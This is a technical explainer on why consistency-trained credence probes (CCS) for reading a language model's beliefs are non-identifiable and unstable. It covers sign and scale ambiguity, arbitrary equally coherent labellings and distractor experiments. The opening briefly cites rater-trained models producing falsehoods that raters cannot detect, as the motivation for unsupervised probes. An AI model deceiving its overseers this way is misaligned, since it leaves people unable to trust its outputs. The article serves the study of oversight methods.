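# Non-identifiability and instability of consistency-trained credence probes

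## What a consistency-trained credence probe is, and what it would mean for it to be unique

A consistency-trained credence probe is a small classifier that turns the internal activity of a language model into a number between 0 and 1, meant to represent the model's degree of belief in a statement. It is trained without labels saying which statements are true. The training only penalises outputs that break the laws of probability, such as probabilities for a statement and its negation that do not sum to one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), as a way to find out what a model "knows" without relying on what it writes. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may produce falsehoods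 that the raters cannot detect. People cannot supply reliable labels in such cases either, so a method that needs none is attractive.

Whether the probe's output should be called a belief depends partly on whether only one probe satisfies the training criterion or many satisfy it equally well.

### Activations, probes and credences

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of entries long, called the activations at that layer and token position. We can picture each list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. If the points for true statements lie mostly on one side of that space and the points for false statements on the other, an observer can use the activations to judge whether a statement is true, whatever text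 the model goes on to produce.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives θ·x + b, where θ is the vector of weights. Geometrically, θ is a direction, and the sum measures how far along it x lies. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Sums of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Researchers ordinarily fit θ and b to statements with known labels. High accuracy then shows that the labels can be decoded from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this does not establish the model's own computations depend on that information.

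A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 ought to have credence 0.3 in no rain. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), the hypothesis behind CCS is that if language models represent knowledge, they probably represent it as credences that follow the laws of probability. CCS looks for a direction whose outputs follow those laws, in the hope that this direction represents the model's knowledge.

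### The CCS procedure

The researcher starts with a set of questions that each have two mutually exclusive answers and builds a contrast pair from each question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the two texts might end in "positive" and "negative". The researcher then runs both texts through the language model, keeping its weights fixed, and records the activations for each. Burns and colleagues by default used the activations at the last token in the last layer.

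The most obvious difference between the two halves of a pair is the final word. A probe that detected only "Yes" could output 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No". Its outputs would always sum to one, but they would carry no information about cats. CCS therefore normalises the two halves separately, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Both groups then have a mean of zero, and each vector represents how its text differs from the average text with the same ending. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the vectors, though they considered this less important.

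A probe p = σ(θ·x + b) now assigns p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss and the second is the confidence loss. Take a pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The outputs sum to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the pair's total loss is 0.05. A probe that always output 0.5 would have no consistency loss, but its confidence loss would be 0.25 on each pair. Always outputting 0 would eliminate the confidence loss but raise the consistency loss to 1 per pair.

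Burns and colleagues started from a random θ of unit length, ran 1,000 passes of gradient descent, repeated this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The fitting uses no labels. To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the probability of "yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the worked pair these are 0.9 and 0.8, so the credence is 0.85 and the answer is "yes", although the loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes".

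*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) shows that the yes/no answer depends on the two normalised activations only through their difference, the displacement vector x⁺ − x⁻. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ exceeds p⁻. Because the sigmoid is increasing, this happens exactly when θ·x⁺ + b exceeds θ·x⁻ + b. The constant b cancels, so the condition is that θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive.

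The confidence loss does more than rule out the 0.5 answer. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on a middle layer of Llama-2-7b with either the confidence loss or the consistency loss removed, using five datasets on which full CCS scored between 87% and 100%. Average accuracy was 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, but only 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. Ruling out the 0.5 answer by other means did not restore the lost accuracy. Their explanation is that outputs near 0 or 1 require θ·x to be large in size, which is easiest along directions in which the activations vary a great deal. The confidence loss therefore also pulls the probe towards whatever is prominent in the activations, even though the rationale for CCS is consistency.

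### What Burns and colleagues claimed

Many properties of a text affect a language model's activations, but the case for CCS rests on the claim that truth has a structure that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If that is right, a search for consistency should find truth or something close to it.

In support, Burns and colleagues reported results for six models and ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers fell on each side, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression on the same activations, a supervised probe that serves as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. These averages omit the model T0, whose training data had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation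 across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for direct questioning. When the researchers put absurdly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of direct questioning on the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They noted that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so it is unclear whether the model was misled or simply faced unfamiliar input.

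In 2022 it was surprising that anyone could sort true from false this well using unlabelled activations. These numbers are much weaker evidence for the scarcity claim. In the same experiments, Burns and colleagues also classified by the single direction along which the displacement vectors varied most, and this method scored 70.1% without any consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues later challenged the scarcity claim directly by proving that arbitrary yes/no features of the questions satisfy the loss equally well.

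CCS is still a standard baseline. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 models alongside other techniques that use no labels for the target task. None performed reliably on datasets where some other feature was more prominent than truth, where the training examples were mostly of one kind, or where some questions had no definite answer.

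### Identifiability and instability

Suppose you learn only that two numbers add up to 10. Many pairs of numbers fit that evidence equally well, so hearing it a thousand times will not tell you either number. Statisticians would call the sum identifiable and the individual numbers non-identifiable.

The same idea applies to a probe. With an unlimited supply of contrast pairs, there may be many probes that reach the same lowest loss, and the training criterion gives no basis for choosing among them. Joshi and colleagues call such a set an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value for every probe in the set, and non-identifiable otherwise. Asking whether a CCS probe is identifiable therefore requires specifying a quantity, since the probes might all have the same value for one quantity but different values for another.

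*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this to interpretability research in general. It calls a task identifiable if it has a unique best explanation, apart from symmetries that researchers have agreed in advance to accept. When there is no unique best explanation, it recommends reporting the whole class of equally good ones. An explanation is good, in this framework, if its answers match quantities measured in the network. CCS fits the framework badly because its loss compares the probe's two outputs only with each other. The loss never compares them with a belief measured in the model, so nothing in it ties the probe to such a belief, even if one exists.

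Stricter criteria can also fail to pick out a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines identifiability of explanation as having exactly one valid explanation under fixed standards of validity. In its experiments on small trained networks, many incompatible explanations passed causal tests perfectly.

A procedure is unstable if its result changes with choices that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets the starting value of θ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this variation as estimation error, separate from non-identifiability, although the two often occur together. When many probes reach the same loss, different seeds can easily lead to different probes. But results can also vary when there is only one best probe, because the search can get stuck before reaching it. Fixing the seed gives the same probe every time, even if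 other probes reach the same loss. Schouten and Bloem removed the dependence on the seed by replacing the random search with a calculation that has no random start, but this cannot by itself show that the resulting direction is the one that carries the model's beliefs.

### Direction, answers and credences

Two probes agree in direction if their weight vectors θ point the same way, in answers if they give the same yes/no verdicts, and in credences if they return the same numbers. Probes with different parameters are functionally equivalent if they give the same answers on all inputs of interest.

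A toy case shows how these come apart. Let activations have just two entries, and suppose that in every text of interest the two entries happen to be equal. For one question the normalised activations are (1, 1) for the "Yes" text and (−1, −1) for the "No" text. Here are three probes, all with b = 0:

| Probe | θ | Credence in "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.88 | yes |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.88 | yes |
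| C | (0.2, 0) | 0.55 | yes |

A and B point at right angles to each other, yet return identical credences on this question and every other of the same kind. A and C share a direction and always give the same answers, but one returns credences far from 0.5 and the other returns credences close to it. So neither agreement in direction nor agreement in credences guarantees the other, but either one guarantees agreement in answers, which is the weakest of the three. All this holds only for the stated inputs. On a question with activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), A returns a credence of 0.88, a "yes", while B returns 0.12, a "no".

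Schouten and Bloem point out that a training set can easily contain fewer examples than real activations have dimensions, in which case the data leave some directions unconstrained. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, have a similar problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many geometrically distinct vectors have equivalent effects on behaviour.

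Each kind of agreement has its own measure. For directions it is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For answers it is the share of questions on which two probes give the same answer, a comparison that Fry and colleagues recommend adding to cosine similarity. For credences it is a comparison of the numbers themselves. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, similarly distinguish a whole network's "hard" predictions, the classes it chooses, from its "soft" predictions, the scores behind those choices. Equal accuracy does not show that two probes agree. Two probes that are each right 70% of the time may make their mistakes on entirely different questions, and they would then contradict each other on 60% of all questions.

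Which kind of agreement matters depends on the use. A classifier needs only stable answers, whereas intervening on the model along θ requires a stable direction. The claim that a probe has found the model's credence requires agreement in the probabilities, and here the early evidence is discouraging. Burns and colleagues listed calibration of the probabilities among the improvements still to make, and their headline accuracy concerns only the answers. On one dataset of yes/no questions, Fry and colleagues compared probes on two parts of UnifiedQA: the encoder, which processes the input, and the decoder, which generates the answer. The outputs on the encoder looked far more confident, but accuracy was 52.3% there and 97.8% on the decoder. They proposed to stop reading CCS outputs as probabilities. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still treats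 the output as the model's internal estimate of whether a proposition is true.

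## The sign and scale that the training loss leaves open

Even if training has found a direction θ along which true and false statements separate well, the CCS loss does not determine which end of that direction means "true" or how far from 0.5 the outputs should lie. Both must be set some other way.

### A probe and its mirror image

The sigmoid function has the property that σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Replacing (θ, b) by (−θ, −b) reverses the sign of θ·x + b for every text, and so turns every output p into 1 − p. The mirrored probe gives the opposite answer to every question, yet its consistency loss is the same:

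((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)².

The original confidence loss is not quite symmetric. In the worked pair from the previous section, the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 gave a total loss of 0.05. Mirroring changes them to 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is still 0.01, but the smaller output is now 0.1, so the confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and the total from 0.05 to 0.02. In general, mirroring a pair lowers its loss by

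(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1) × (1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|).

This is positive when the outputs sum to more than one and negative when they sum to less. It has nothing to do with which statement is true. The asymmetry arises because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, which pulls all outputs downwards. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a probe that can only output a constant k. Its loss is k² + (2k − 1)², which is lowest at k = 0.4 rather than 0.5. They correct the bias by replacing the confidence loss with

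min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)².

The worked pair and its mirror image now both have a total loss of 0.02. With this version of the loss, which Schouten and Bloem also use, every probe has exactly the same loss as its mirror image on every possible dataset. The sign is therefore non-identifiable in the strict sense, and adding more contrast pairs cannot determine it.

Adding another law of rational belief does not always determine the sign. VINC-S, a successor to CCS developed by the research group EleutherAI, also requires a probe to give roughly equal credences to paraphrases of the same statement. Equal credences remain equal when each is subtracted from one, so a probe and its inverse satisfy this requirement equally well.

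### Settling the sign with labels

Burns and colleagues settled the sign in their evaluations by scoring both versions of the probe on the test set and reporting the higher accuracy. This uses one bit of information from the test labels. Most of their test sets had 400 questions. If a classifier tossed a coin for each one, its number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of 10, or 2.5 percentage points, and its accuracy would differ from 50% by about 2 points on average. Reporting the higher accuracy would therefore raise its expected score only from 50% to about 52%. On 20 questions, the same rule would raise it to about 59%.

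*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still reports the better of the two directions for CCS. It also reports the best layer, which uses further label information. Its CCS figures are 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on the Alpaca benchmark. On a test set of a few hundred questions, 53% would be hard to distinguish from chance accuracy raised by choosing the sign and layer after seeing the labels.

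A cleaner procedure is to choose the sign on one set of labelled examples and measure performance on another. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for detecting false or unsupported model outputs. They trained CCS without labels, then used the training examples' labels to decide whether to flip its scores. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad response gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, for which chance is 50%. On question answering, CCS reached between 54% and 62% across four models.

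If a probe separates true from false well, finding its sign takes few labelled questions. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of questions in one orientation and 20% in the other. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 labelled questions picks the better orientation about 99% of the time. For a probe that is right on 55%, a vote over 100 labelled questions picks the better orientation only about 84% of the time.

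The sign is harder to choose when a probe is right about one group of questions and wrong about another. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this with a character called Alice, who classifies texts by topic and deliberately gives wrong answers about companies. Half of their texts were about companies, so a probe that tracked Alice's answers perfectly would be right on 50% of the questions, and so would the same probe with its sign flipped. Because overall accuracy could not settle the sign, they chose it using only the other texts. Had they used only the company texts, they would have chosen the opposite sign, making the probe right about companies and wrong about everything else. Using labels to choose the sign is harmless only if the sign that is right on the labelled questions is also right on the questions of interest. Nobody can check this directly if people cannot answer the questions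 of interest.

### The score of an untrained probe

Choosing the sign can raise a linear probe's accuracy far more than the coin-toss calculation suggests. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested untrained CCS probes with their usual random starting weights. The tests used UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. With the sign chosen in the usual way, the untrained probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets.

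This is possible because one linear probe's answers to different questions are not independent coin tosses. Suppose that each displacement vector has two parts. One part lies along a fixed axis, pointing forwards if the right answer is "yes" and backwards if it is "no". The other is random noise spread evenly over a large number of dimensions. A random θ almost always has some small component along the axis, which makes it right more often than not or wrong more often than not. Choosing the sign turns the second case into the first. If r is the length of the axis part divided by the typical length of the noise, the average accuracy after choosing the sign is

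1/2 + arctan(r)/π.

This equals 75% when the two parts are equally long and about 60% when the noise is three times as long. Without the sign choice, the average would be 50% in both cases. That single bit of label information therefore adds 25 points in the first case and about 10 in the second, rather than 2. Real activations are messier, but the calculation shows how an untrained probe can score above chance.

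Fry and colleagues reported random probes alongside CCS on five datasets, using a smaller version of UnifiedQA. Their average accuracies, rounded to whole percentages, were:

| Activations | Random probe | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 64 | 69 | 88 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 63 | 83 | 91 |
| DeBERTa | 73 | 77 | 91 |
| GPT-Neo | 56 | 55 | 76 |

CCS scores far above the random probes on the UnifiedQA decoder, slightly above them in two rows and level with them on GPT-Neo. In some cases, which the averages don't show, training made the results worse. With DeBERTa on the yes/no question dataset BoolQ, random probes averaged 71% and CCS scored 66%. On AG News, a news classification task, random probes averaged 65% and CCS scored 50%. But on film reviews, random probes averaged 81% and CCS scored 96%.

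In a comment on Roger's post, Burns accepted that future work should use the random-probe baseline but disputed the claim that CCS does not beat it by a large margin, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. Burns also took the high random scores as further evidence that directions with high accuracy are prominent in the activations, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues' results partly support that doubt, since their random probes averaged only 56% on GPT-Neo. But comparing CCS with 50% is not enough, because an accuracy of 70% is well above random probes that score 52% and below ones that score 73%.

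### The conjunction method

Burns and colleagues also described a way to find the sign without labels. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" on opposite sides. If the probe separates true statements from false ones, one of these is true and the other is false, even if we don't yet know which. "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must then be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. The side where the probe puts the "and" sentence is therefore the false side.

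This works because swapping true and false preserves the rule for negation but not the rules for "and" and "or". The mirrored probe calls the "and" sentence true and the "or" sentence false, as though the two words had swapped meanings. Knowing what "and" means is therefore enough to determine the probe's sign, without a label for whether Paris is in Spain. Burns and colleagues offered this only as a possibility in principle.

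Normalisation creates a practical problem when a test set consists entirely of conjunctions that join one statement from each side. Researchers usually normalise separately for each prompt format, subtracting the average activation. All of these conjunctions are false, so the subtraction removes whatever their activations share because they are false. The displacement vectors then average to zero, and the probe cannot put them all on one side. Canavan and colleagues note more generally that CCS is designed for balanced training sets. A workable test would also include conjunctions of two statements from the same side. The conjunctions from one side are true and those from the other are false, and the mixed conjunctions should resemble the false group.

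The method also needs a probe that works on conjunctions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with truth probes trained on simple factual statements. The probes transferred to both conjunctions and disjunctions, with better results on conjunctions for three topics: animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. This is encouraging because the method needs only one bit, the sign. If a probe puts 60% of 200 conjunctions on the correct side and its errors are independent, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. But a systematic error would not average out. A probe that responded to any true clause would put mixed conjunctions on the true side and return the wrong sign. The "or" sentences provide a check, since the test has failed if they land on the same side as the "and" sentences.

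Conjunctions may identify the sign less reliably when the statements are harder to judge. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes generalise significantly worse when judging a statement takes a few more steps. A researcher could use only easy conjunctions, but anyone who can write those can usually label their parts as well. The method's modest advantage over labels is then that it does not assume the model agrees with people about whether the parts are true.

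Even if the conjunctions work perfectly, other coherent sets of opinions pass the same test. For example, a character who believes every popular misconception but reasons correctly with "and" and "or" will reject the conjunction of a statement they accept and one they reject. The method would therefore orient a probe for this character's opinions so that high outputs mean "the character believes it", just as it would for the model's own beliefs, if the model has any. The method rules out the mirror image of a set of beliefs but does not show whose beliefs they are. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect added consistency requirements in general, because a representation of any agent's beliefs will naturally satisfy them.

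The method can also assign an orientation to a probe that doesn't track beliefs. Suppose a probe detects whether a text contains a particular word. A conjunction contains the word whenever either part does, so the probe would put mixed conjunctions, in which only one part contains the word, on the "contains the word" side. The method would then label that side false.

### No finite best scale

Now suppose the sign is known. Multiplying θ by a positive constant changes the credences but not the yes/no answers, which depend only on whether θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. (If single texts are classified by whether p exceeds 0.5, those classifications also stay the same, provided b is zero or is multiplied by the same constant.) If the probe gives a pair scores of +c and −c before the sigmoid, the outputs σ(c) and σ(−c) sum to one, so the only remaining loss is the confidence loss, which equals σ(−c)².

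| c | Credence in "yes" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000000002 |

The loss keeps falling as c grows but never reaches zero, as Schouten and Bloem also observe of the confidence loss. If a probe gives opposite scores of this kind to every training pair, doubling θ always lowers the loss. No length of θ minimizes the loss, so the reported credence depends on when training stops and how strongly the weights are constrained.

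Those settings vary between teams. Burns and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and, according to Roger, their optimiser's default weight decay of 0.01, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Farquhar and colleagues used no weight decay, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the Chinchilla model and 0.01 for their T5 models. Li and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. Two teams could find exactly the same direction in the same activations and still report different credences because of these choices, none of which reflects how sure the language model is.

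Losing the scale has little effect on a probe's answers. Schouten and Bloem restricted θ to unit length and also removed directions in which the training data did not vary. On the five datasets where they made the comparison, average accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary CCS. Their alternative to CCS computes the direction as an eigenvector. Any nonzero multiple of an eigenvector, including its negative, is also an eigenvector, so this method determines neither the scale nor the sign.

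The loss also penalizes correct credences when the model is uncertain. Suppose a model had credence 0.7 in a statement and 0.3 in its negation, and a probe reported those numbers. They are coherent, but their loss is 0.3² = 0.09. Doubling θ would change the outputs to 0.84 and 0.16 and lower the loss to 0.024. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as a second consistency requirement, the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. That law applies to truth values. A person can accept that a coin has landed either heads or tails and still have credence 0.5 in heads. In probability theory, the law requires only that the credence in "heads or not heads" be one.

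This matters for using a probe to recognise questions that a model cannot answer, one use of confidence scores that Canavan and colleagues discuss. A rule such as "ignore credences below 0.9" would reject the pair when c = 1 but accept it after further training raised c to 3.

Multiplying θ by a positive number preserves the order of the credences if the two scores in each pair are exact opposites. Otherwise the order can change, so a higher credence does not always indicate greater confidence. For example, suppose one question has scores of 1 and −1 and another has scores of 3 and 0.5. Their credences are 0.73 and 0.67, so the first question ranks higher. Multiplying θ by 0.2 changes the credences to 0.55 and 0.56, and the second question then ranks higher.

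### Confidence and accuracy on new questions

Fry and colleagues trained CCS probes on the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA. On BoolQ, the encoder probe gave confident outputs but did far worse than the decoder probe, whose outputs clustered around 0.5. The encoder probe's accuracy was 52%, below the 60% that random probes averaged on the same activations. A supervised probe reached 89%, so the activations held useful information that the CCS probe did not capture. Multiplying the decoder probe's θ by a large constant and the encoder probe's by a small one would reverse which probe looks confident without changing any answers.

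Roger found a related problem by measuring the CCS loss on questions not seen in training. Trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher test loss than a probe that always outputs 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2. The trained probes had overfitted. Their outputs were confident and coherent on the training pairs but often confident and incoherent on new ones, with both "yes" and "no" rated true or both rated false. Removing the weight decay made the test loss much worse and accuracy somewhat worse.

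A probe can have a very high loss and still answer correctly. Suppose the "Yes" text of a new pair gets a score of 1, the "No" text gets 0.5, and "yes" is correct. The outputs are 0.73 and 0.62, and the loss is 0.51. If θ is four times as long, the outputs become 0.98 and 0.88, and the loss rises to 1.52. The answer is "yes" in both cases because the first output is larger, and the averaged credence stays at about 0.55. Roger saw a cluster of such averages near 0.5 on the test questions. A reader might take them for uncertainty, when in fact the probe had assigned high probabilities to two contradictory statements.

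Burns replied that loss is interesting but that accuracy is "quite a bit more important overall". He treats CCS as a clustering method for sorting statements into true and false. On this view, the distinction between training and test data is not essential, because researchers can add the questions they care about to the unlabelled training set. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a classifier, but it does not justify treating its outputs as credences. They were called credences because they were coherent, and coherence on the training pairs is what the optimiser was set to produce.

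Labels can correct both sign and scale. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits two numbers, a and d, so that σ(a·s + d), where s is the probe's raw score, matches how often the labelled statements are true. A negative a reverses the sign, and the size of a sets the scale. But if only 60% of the statements with a certain score are true, the corrected output for that score will be about 0.6, even if the language model is almost certain of every one. The correction makes the output a better estimate of whether the statement is true but, in this case, a worse estimate of the model's credence.

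## Why many different classifiers are equally coherent

Reversing all of a probe's answers at once leaves the symmetrised CCS loss unchanged, but a few labelled questions are usually enough to show which way round is correct. Farquhar and colleagues proved the more damaging result that the answers can also be reversed one question at a time, in any combination, without raising the loss. For 600 questions there are 2^600 possible lists of yes/no answers, and the loss itself gives no reason to prefer the true one.

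### The two theorems

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It might assign 1 when the right answer is "yes", when the question begins with "Are", or when a coin lands heads. According to Theorem 1, the probe with outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged credence is h.

The proof is to substitute the probe's two outputs, h and 1 − h, into the loss. They always sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero, and the total loss is as low as it can be. The averaged credence is [h + 1 − (1 − h)]/2 = h, so the probe answers "yes" exactly where h is 1.

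A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so no real CCS probe matches this one. Theorem 2 covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1 and uses the symmetrised loss. For any probe p and any rival list of answers g, there is a probe p′ that has the same loss as p and gives every answer in g. Where p already gives the answer in g, p′ copies both of p's outputs. Everywhere else, p′ replaces each output with one minus that output.

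Only the changed questions need a proof. On each of them p′ is the mirror image of p, and mirroring leaves a pair's symmetrised loss unchanged. The averaged credence c becomes 1 − c, which lies on the other side of 0.5 and reverses the answer. (A credence of exactly 0.5 would stay where it is, so the theorem needs an exception for ties.)

In the table below, one probe gives the true answers to four questions. Its rival answers "yes" whenever the question begins with "Are".

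| Question | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | First-word probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 (yes) | 0.9, 0.2 (yes) | 0.02 |
| Are whales fish? | 0.1, 0.7 (no) | 0.9, 0.3 (yes) | 0.05 |
| Is Paris in France? | 0.8, 0.1 (yes) | 0.2, 0.9 (no) | 0.02 |
| Is iron a gas? | 0.3, 0.8 (no) | 0.3, 0.8 (no) | 0.05 |

Both probes have an average loss of 0.035. Flipping the sign of one would not reconcile them, because they would then disagree on the other two questions.

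The original case for CCS was that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. The theorems refute this as a claim about the loss, but the proofs allow a probe to be any function, so the claim could still hold for linear probes on real activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express the rival classifiers, or that training may not find them. The classifier that training finds depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the language model, and Farquhar and colleagues see no principled reason why these should favour knowledge.

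### What a linear probe can express

For small training sets, we can count the rivals that a linear probe can express. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the normalised activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts in pair i, for n contrast pairs. Normalisation makes the uᵢ and the vᵢ each sum to zero, so the 2n vectors span at most 2n − 2 dimensions. Suppose no other linear relations hold among them, which requires the activations to have dimension d ≥ 2n − 2. Then some θ produces any scores θ·uᵢ and θ·vᵢ we choose, provided that the "Yes" scores sum to zero and so do the "No" scores.

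For any labelling with k "yes" answers and n − k "no" answers, with at least one of each, we can give the "Yes" text a score of t/k where the label is "yes" and −t/(n − k) where it is "no". These scores sum to t − t = 0. Each "No" text gets the negative of its partner's score, so those scores also sum to zero, and we set b = 0. Only the confidence loss then remains, which is σ(−t/k)² for pairs labelled "yes" and σ(−t/(n − k))² for pairs labelled "no". Both approach zero as t grows, so a linear probe can bring the training loss as close to zero as we like for every labelling that uses both answers.

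With 600 pairs, 2n − 2 is 1,198, so activations with 4,096 entries easily satisfy the condition. A linear probe can then fit any of 2^600 − 2 labellings, roughly 4 × 10^180. If 300 of the labels are "yes", setting t to 3,000 gives scores of 10 and −10 and a loss of about 0.000000002 per pair, whether the labels are correct or chosen by tossing a coin.

With 1,024 entries the condition fails, and we can no longer choose all the scores freely. But it is enough for all the scores to have the right signs, because multiplying θ and b by a large constant then brings the loss close to zero. By a classical result in geometry, a flat boundary can separate almost every labelling of N randomly placed points in D dimensions if N is well below 2D. Here N is 1,200 and 2D is 2,048. So for random vectors, almost every labelling is still possible, though some become impossible once there are more pairs than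 dimensions.

Unlike random activations, real ones vary a lot in some directions and very little in most. Fitting coin tosses may therefore take a θ with a very large norm, which weight decay and a limited number of training steps discourage. Still, this calculation helps explain the overfitting that Roger found.

### Unbalanced labels

The derivation excludes two labellings, all "yes" and all "no", however many dimensions the space has. Because the uᵢ sum to zero and so do the vᵢ, the projected displacements θ·(uᵢ − vᵢ) sum to zero over the training set, so they can't be all positive or all negative. If the right answer to every training question is "yes", no CCS probe can answer all of them correctly.

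Less extreme imbalance also does harm. Suppose that before normalisation, the displacement along a truth direction is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a share q of the answers is "yes", subtracting the average moves the means of the two groups to 2(1 − q) and −2q. The table gives the accuracy of a probe that uses exactly this direction, and the variance that truth contributes to the displacements.

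| Share of "yes" answers | Centres of the two groups | Accuracy | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and −1 | 98% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.2 and −1.8 | 69% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 and −1.98 | 52% | 0.04 |

The fall in accuracy comes entirely from the threshold. The groups are still two units apart, so the probe ranks the questions as well as before. The loss of variance is harder to repair. CCS favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. At 99%, truth contributes only a twenty-fifth of the variance it contributes in a balanced set, so the probe may never find the truth direction.

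Canavan and colleagues tested both kinds of task where imbalance might arise. In one, the training examples were sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe and the rest malicious. In the other, they were solutions to school mathematics problems, with between 0% and 100% of them correct. No method performed reliably. Misplaced thresholds cannot explain this, because the researchers scored only how well each method ranked the test examples. Balancing the training set would solve the problem, but it requires the labels CCS is supposed to do without.

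### Banana and Shed

Collecting more pairs than there are activation dimensions rules out most arbitrary labellings, but a probe can still track a property that has its own direction in the activations and, like truth, reverses within each pair. Such a probe keeps its low loss however many pairs are collected, so the tracked feature is non-identifiable in the strict sense. Whether language models contain such properties is an empirical question.

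Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a feature unrelated to sentiment to film reviews. They made a contrast pair from each review, with one text ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then appended "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both texts for the other half. They recorded the activations in layer 30 of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On these they fitted CCS, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the displacement vectors vary most, and k-means, which sorts those vectors into two clusters. They fitted each method with 50 random seeds.

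All three methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, though this varied by seed. A plot of the activations showed that the model still represented the sentiment of the reviews, but less prominently than the added word.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why CCS and PCA tend to fall for the same features. Let X and Y be the projections of the "Yes" and "No" activations onto some direction. Both have a mean of zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

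Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The squared terms are large when the scores lie far from zero, which the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which the consistency loss rewards. A direction along which the displacements have a large variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

The effect varied by model and task. Chinchilla gave similar results on yes/no questions about a passage, but on a topic classification task CCS sometimes found the correct topic and sometimes the random word. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected.

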